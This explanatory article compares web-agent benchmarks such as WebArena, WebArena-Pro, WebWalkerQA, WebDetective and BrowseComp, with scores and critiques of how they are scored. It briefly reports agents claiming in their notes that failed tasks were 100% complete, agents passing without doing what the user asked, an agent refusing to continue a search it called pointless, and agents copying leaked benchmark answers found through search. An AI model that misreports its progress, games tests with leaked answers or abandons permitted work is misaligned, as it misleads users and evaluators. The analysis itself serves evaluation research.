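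| Model | Success rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% | NorthCUA team |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6% | NorthCUA team |
| Kimi K3 | 71.6% | Nex-AGI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.3% | Qwen team |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 70.4% | NorthCUA team |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | NorthCUA team |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.7% | NorthCUA team |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.8% | NorthCUA team |

NorthCUA-Pro solved 600 of the 812 tasks in a single run, a score with a margin of error of about three points either way, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra could be chance. The agents also ran in different software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, argues that a WebArena score measures the whole system, including its prompts, browser tools and rules for retrying, and recommends the audited version for firm conclusions.

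The 73.9% score and the students' 78.24% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that agents have nearly caught up with people. The students attempted 170 of the original tasks under the original checks, and some of their recorded failures may have been false negatives too. The rise from GPT-4's 14.41% also reflects both better agents and better checks, though the repairs could account for only a small part of so large a change.

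NorthCUA-Pro's results by type of task show where agents still fail:

| Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving data | 245 of 325 | 75.4% |
| Changing a site | 274 of 374 | 73.3% |
| Navigation | 81 of 113 | 71.7% |
| One site only | 583 of 764 | 76.3% |
| Several sites | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |

The different kinds of task are about equally difficult. Navigation tasks are no easier than the others, even though the agent only has to end up on the right page. The number of sites a task involves affects its difficulty much more, because the agent has to carry information from one site to another. One such task is to plan a museum tour and write it into a file on GitLab.

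The smaller NorthCUA-Mini shows the same pattern. Before its final stage of training, it solved 540 of the 764 single-site tasks and 12 of the 48 cross-site tasks. The cross-site tasks were also longer, with a median of 27.5 decisions compared with 10 for the single-site tasks. Because there are only 48 cross-site tasks, a few lucky trials would move the success rate on them by several points.

One of NorthCUA-Pro's trials resembles the sales question that GPT-4 failed in 2023. The agent had to find the best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. It opened the sales report and tried to group the results by quarter, which the form doesn't allow. It then checked the available options, chose months, and entered 1 January and 31 March as the dates. After scrolling through the whole table, it correctly answered "Sprite" on its thirteenth decision.

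### Checking the failures by hand

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026), at the Japanese company Techtouch and the Institute of Science Tokyo, examined how often the original checks still misjudge a recent model. They used 165 WebArena tasks that other researchers had selected to make testing cheaper. They ran GPT-5.5 with 15 or 25 steps, and with or without written directions for the task. In all four settings, the agent kept notes on what each action had achieved. The researchers then reviewed every trial that the original checks had marked as a failure.

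| Steps allowed | Written directions | Program's score | Score after review | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 29.70% | 35.15% | 5.45 |
| 15 | Yes | 29.70% | 36.97% | 7.27 |
| 25 | No | 26.06% | 34.55% | 8.49 |
| 25 | Yes | 30.91% | 38.18% | 7.27 |

The program had missed 47 successes across the four settings, or between 15% and 25% of the real successes in each. In some cases the agent gave the right answer in a form that the check didn't accept. In others it had changed the site correctly, but the final rule didn't detect the change. The errors also affect comparisons between settings. Without written directions, the agent completed six fewer tasks with ten extra steps by the program's count, but after review the difference was one task.

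The reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise the score. Trials like the double post, in which an agent passes without doing quite what the user asked, would still have counted as successes. The true success rate could therefore be lower than the corrected one.

Most of the failures were real. In the best setting, 102 trials remained failures after review, 32 of them mainly because the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. In another 13, the agent answered before it had the evidence. In one trial that required a February sales report, the agent entered the right dates but never ran the report. In seven failed trials, the agent wrote in its notes that the task was 100% complete, so its account of its progress can't replace checking the site.

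GPT-5.5's score of 38.18% is far below the 67.3% that the older GPT-5.4 scored on WebArena Verified. The tasks and checks differ, but such a large gap is probably due mostly to the software around the model. The 25-step limit may be a smaller factor, since three quarters of NorthCUA-Pro's successes took at most about 17 decisions, though one decision can include several actions.

Gan and colleagues reset the websites before each evaluation, but they still suspect that a change from the previous trial carried over into at least one task. This is the same problem as the missing review, and it is easy to overlook because nothing on the page shows that anything is wrong.

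### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by resetting the sites before every task. It is a new benchmark, not a revision of the old one. It has 300 tasks, each with its own template, on 20 new sites modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. In 79 tasks, the agent needs information from a recording or video, such as whether a video about electronics shows anyone soldering.

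Kerboua and colleagues made the tasks harder by having an agent based on a language model try each candidate and discarding those it solved at the first attempt. The success rates therefore can't show whether agents have become better or worse than they were on WebArena.

The scoring also differs. Each task has a short list of criteria, and the agent must meet them all. Some describe the result, such as a file with a certain name and content, and others describe a step on the way, such as opening a particular chat history. One program first checks the site's data or the agent's answer, and another looks for patterns in the addresses and actions. If neither finds that the agent met a criterion, a language model usually reads the record of the trial and decides. Kerboua and colleagues included this judge to credit correct but unexpected solutions, which a check for a fixed browser request can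 miss. They accept that the model will sometimes judge wrongly, a problem that WebArena Verified aimed to eliminate.

Each agent had 50 actions per task. These are some of the results from November 2026:

| Agent software and model | All tasks | One site | Several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% |
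| OpenCode with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| GenericAgent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 35.8% | 18.8% |

The last two rows use the same model. OpenCode is a coding program that Kerboua and colleagues connected to a browser, while GenericAgent is a simpler loop that prompts the model for one action at a time. Most of the 18-point gap probably comes from the software, but not all of it, because the model also received sound and video differently in the two cases. An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the best score, at 37.0%.

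Tasks that span several sites are again the hardest for every agent. There are 96 of them, twice as many as in WebArena, so the evidence is firmer. The best agents score 10 to 15 points lower on these tasks than on single-site tasks, a much smaller drop than NorthCUA-Pro's 41 points on WebArena Verified. Since the agents, sites and tasks all differ, the two drops don't show whether newer agents have become better at working across sites.

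## Web questions whose answers lie several links away

WebArena scores its information-seeking tasks only on the agent's answer. Nogueira and Cho took a step toward this in 2016 with WikiNav-Jeopardy, which used quiz clues but still required the agent to return an article. Several newer benchmarks still have the agent move from page to page but score a short written answer, which changes what we can conclude from a success.

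In WikiNav, the agent can move only by following links, so reaching the target page shows that it followed them. A correct answer to a web question doesn't show this, because the answer is only a few words, which the agent could have got from another source.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) uses the example question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The intended route runs from the Wikipedia page of Cornes, an Australian footballer, to his brother Chad, Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then Nicole's husband Graham, the answer. But an agent could search the web and find a page that names father and son together, or the model could have learned the answer in training. If scoring checks only the name, all three approaches get full marks. If the task were instead to reach Graham's page by links, what the model learned in training could help the agent choose links, but it would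 still have to follow links all the way there.

Three benchmarks take different approaches to questions whose answers lie several links away. *WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebWalkerQA, Song and colleagues built WebDetective, and OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025.

| | WebWalkerQA | WebDetective | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 680 | 200 | 1,266 |
| Where the agent looks | One live website | An altered copy of Wikipedia | The open web |
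| How it moves | Clicks only | Search and page visits | Search and page visits |
| Limit on effort | 15 clicks | 40 uses of its tools | Set by whoever runs the test |

### WebWalkerQA: clicking down from a home page

WebWalkerQA is the closest of the three to link-following. The agent starts at a site's home page with a question and can only click.

Wu and colleagues chose the official websites of conferences, organizations, games and university computer science departments. A program followed the links down from each home page and collected the pages it reached, and GPT-4o wrote questions from those pages. A model was then prompted to reject any question that had a long answer or unnatural wording, or that didn't need all of its source pages. People corrected the remaining questions and answers.

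Half of the questions need one page and half need two. The difficulty of a one-page question depends on how deep the page lies in the site, with level 2 rated easy, level 3 medium and level 4 hard. For a two-page question, Wu and colleagues add the levels of the two pages, for totals of up to 8. Their published ranges for easy, medium and hard overlap, so a total of 4 or 6 could belong to either of two groups.

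Depth corresponds roughly to N_h in WikiNav. The number of source pages does not correspond well to N_q, because a second source page makes a question harder, whereas extra sentences in the query made WikiNav easier.

At each step, the agent gets the page's text and a list of its links, and picks one to follow. A separate prompt, which Wu and colleagues call the critic, has the model note anything useful and judge after every click whether the notes are enough to answer the question. This judgment replaces WikiNav's stop action. GPT-4 then compares the answer with the recorded one.

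The table shows the share of right answers for the best agent that could only click, the best commercial search system, and a model that had to answer from memory:

| Pages needed | Difficulty | GPT-4o, clicking | Tongyi, searching | o1-preview, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Easy | 55.0% | 41.3% | 16.3% |
| One | Medium | 50.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| One | Hard | 30.0% | 41.7% | 9.2% |
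| Two | Easy | 47.5% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Two | Medium | 34.3% | 41.4% | 10.7% |
| Two | Hard | 15.8% | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| All | | 37.5% | 40.7% | 9.9% |

The agent that clicked scored much lower when answers lay deeper in the site. From easy to hard, its score fell by almost half on one-page questions and by two thirds on two-page ones. Its successful trials took between three and seven clicks on average, well under the limit. With another model, Qwen-Plus, accuracy still rose as Wu and colleagues raised the limit from 5 clicks to 25.

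Tongyi's score hardly changed with depth, because a search engine that has indexed a page can return it however many clicks separate it from the home page. On the hardest two-page questions, Tongyi got 41 of 120 right and the clicking agent 19. So a search engine can skip the path, and for a system that uses one, the depth levels say little about difficulty. Tongyi was the exception, though. Most of the search systems did worse on deep pages, and Kimi fell from 77.5% on easy one-page questions to 40.8% on hard ones. (Tongyi belongs to Alibaba, and so does the laboratory that built the benchmark.)

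WebWalkerQA is therefore a test of navigation only if agents are barred from searching, and later users don't always keep that rule. *BrowseMaster* (2025), for example, presents an agent that can use a search engine and tests it on WebWalkerQA, among other benchmarks. Such an agent's score is not comparable with the 37.5%.

The low scores from memory suggest that few models could have answered without browsing, at least in early 2025. One question was where and when the Materials Research Society would hold its 2025 autumn meeting. OpenAI's o1 replied that its knowledge ended in October 2023, before the society had announced the meeting. The meeting took place a year ago, so a model trained since then may well know from memory that it was in Boston. The websites are also live, so a page can change or disappear and leave the recorded answer out of date.

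The score does not measure whether the agent visited the right page. Qwen-Plus averaged 1.67 clicks in its successful trials on level 2 pages with a simple prompt, so either some of those pages are one click from the home page, or the model sometimes answered without reaching them.

An agent can also reach the right page and still answer incorrectly. In one trial, the agent found the page about a conference's Inclusive Connections Lounge but got the question wrong because it had to calculate a length of time from information on the page. A benchmark that scored agents on reaching the right page would have counted this trial as a success.

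### WebDetective: finding the evidence and using it

Song and colleagues argue that the wording of most multi-page questions reveals too much about how to find the answer. HotpotQA, an older collection, has questions like "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", where the agent only has to follow the hops in order. Other questions describe the answer by its features. For example, a question could describe Graham Cornes as a radio presenter and former footballer who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. An agent can answer it by looking for someone who fits the description, without working out a route.

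WebDetective's questions have neither kind of hint. They average 71 characters and vary little in length, and their difficulty comes from the hidden route to the answer. About 55% of the questions need two hops, 31% need three and the rest need more.

Song and colleagues make each question from an ordinary one whose answer is a single link away, for example through the link from Kane Cornes to his father. They remove that link and use breadth-first search to find the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia. The sentence containing each link on the route becomes a piece of evidence.

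Most routes found this way have nothing to do with the question, so a language model, Qwen3-235B, had to pass three checks on each one:

- it could not answer the question without any evidence
- it could answer with all the evidence
- it failed again whenever one piece was missing

Two researchers then reviewed about 450 surviving questions and kept 200.

These checks are good but imperfect. The first tests only one model's memory, and a larger model may know the answer. The answer may also not strictly follow from the steps of the route. For example, a man's brother's stepmother's husband is usually the man's own father, but not if the brothers have different fathers.

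Song and colleagues also mask names in their copy of Wikipedia, so that the agent can discover each page on the route only after visiting the one before it. A search for Graham Cornes's name at the start should find nothing. However, the masking seems incomplete in one of their own examples, where the agent must find which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended route goes through the single on which the song first appeared. They note that an agent could instead go to the page for the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in its discography, where complete masking would have hidden the album's name. They accept such routes as valid.

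#### Did the agent have what it needed?

WebDetective's main contribution is to check what the agent had found before it answered. For each piece of evidence, Song and colleagues record whether the agent visited the page. If it didn't, they test whether the model already knows the fact by asking it to complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother". A trial counts as having sufficient knowledge if the agent visited the page or knew the fact for every piece of evidence, or if a language model acting as judge can answer the question from the pages the agent visited.

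They then measure how well the agent used that knowledge, with an F1 score like the one Ziomek and colleagues used for links. Recall is the share of trials with sufficient knowledge that end in a correct answer. Precision is the share of all attempted answers that are correct and come from trials with sufficient knowledge.

| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Use of knowledge (F1) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
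| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 56.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 48.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 24.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 72.5% | 24.2% | 21.5% |

These models are all from 2025. Qwen3 had the information it needed about as often as o3-Pro did, but gave fewer than half as many right answers. A single success rate would have shown only the difference in right answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is combining evidence rather than finding it.

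That conclusion is probably too strong because of the sentences used to test memory. A model that completes "Kane Cornes has brother" correctly gets credit for knowing the fact, but the sentence also contains the hint that the brother matters, which was removed from the benchmark question. Some of the failures that look like poor use of evidence may be failures to work out which facts were relevant.

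The published scores allow a rough count of the right answers that the agent reached without the evidence. O3-Pro gave 112 right answers, but its F1 score implies that it had sufficient knowledge in only about 83 of those trials, or about three quarters. In 14 of the others, it searched and took no more hops than the intended route, which Song and colleagues credit as a sensible mix of searching and remembering. The agent may not have followed the links in all 83 trials either, because remembered facts also count as knowledge.

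The models seldom admitted that they didn't know. GPT-5 lacked sufficient knowledge in 42 of the 200 trials but declined to answer in only three. Other models gave up too soon. One found that Kane had a brother called Chad, but refused to open Chad's page and declared further searching pointless. Masking may add to this problem, because an agent can't easily tell whether the researchers have hidden a name or it just hasn't looked for it yet.

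### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

BrowseComp has no start page or intended route. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its questions, on subjects such as history, science and entertainment, to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. Song and colleagues put them in the group of questions that describe the answer by its features. Checking that Graham Cornes fits the description above takes a few searches, but finding him means ruling out other former footballers who went into radio, unless one clue leads straight to him.

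Such a question has no fixed number of hops, because the agent can start anywhere and a good search may lead straight to the right page. The question writers instead gauged difficulty by testing the questions on the systems of the time, confirming that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research all failed. Each extra clue helps to identify the answer, but only some help the agent find it, as with the sentences of a WikiNav query.

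An agent can't use search to skip the path here, because searching is the task. Testing ChatGPT without browsing guarded against answers from memory, but only for the models of early 2025. A newer model may recognise the person or event from the description and use the web only to confirm it, and it would get the same score as a model that found the answer by searching.

Agents soon did much better. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 as a single agent and 93.3% for several agents working together. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, according to the leaderboard kept by the company Steel. A budget of tokens or searches limits how far an agent can browse, much as a hop limit does, and testers choose very different budgets.

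An agent's score depends partly on its search engine. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, compared four search providers while holding the model fixed. Its best result, in August 2026, was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 rounds of searching. Chen et al. (2026) found that on one fixed set of documents a better search program could double an agent's accuracy. They also point out that the web changes, so a question may be easier or harder a year later.

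#### When the answer is on the web

Open search gives agents another way to get an answer without working it out. Researchers discuss benchmarks in papers, blog posts and code repositories, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto public pages that a model can find through search. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, describes the general problem, in which a search returns a page containing both the test question and its answer, which the agent can copy. Chen et al. cite a finding that a single website exposed 3% of the answers to another difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam.

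In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such leaks inflate the scores of agents that search the web. A scorer who sees only the final answer can't detect a leak, and reading the record of every search is slow. WebDetective avoids the problem because its agents never leave the altered copy of Wikipedia. WebWalkerQA is fairly safe as long as the agent only clicks within one official site, which is unlikely to publish the benchmark's answers, but it loses that protection when testers add a search engine.

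Chen et al. replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so every agent searches the same pages and testers can change the search program separately from the model. This keeps scores comparable over time, as frozen copies of Wikipedia do for link-following benchmarks. A model can still remember the answer, and the final score still doesn't show which pages the agent needed to find it.
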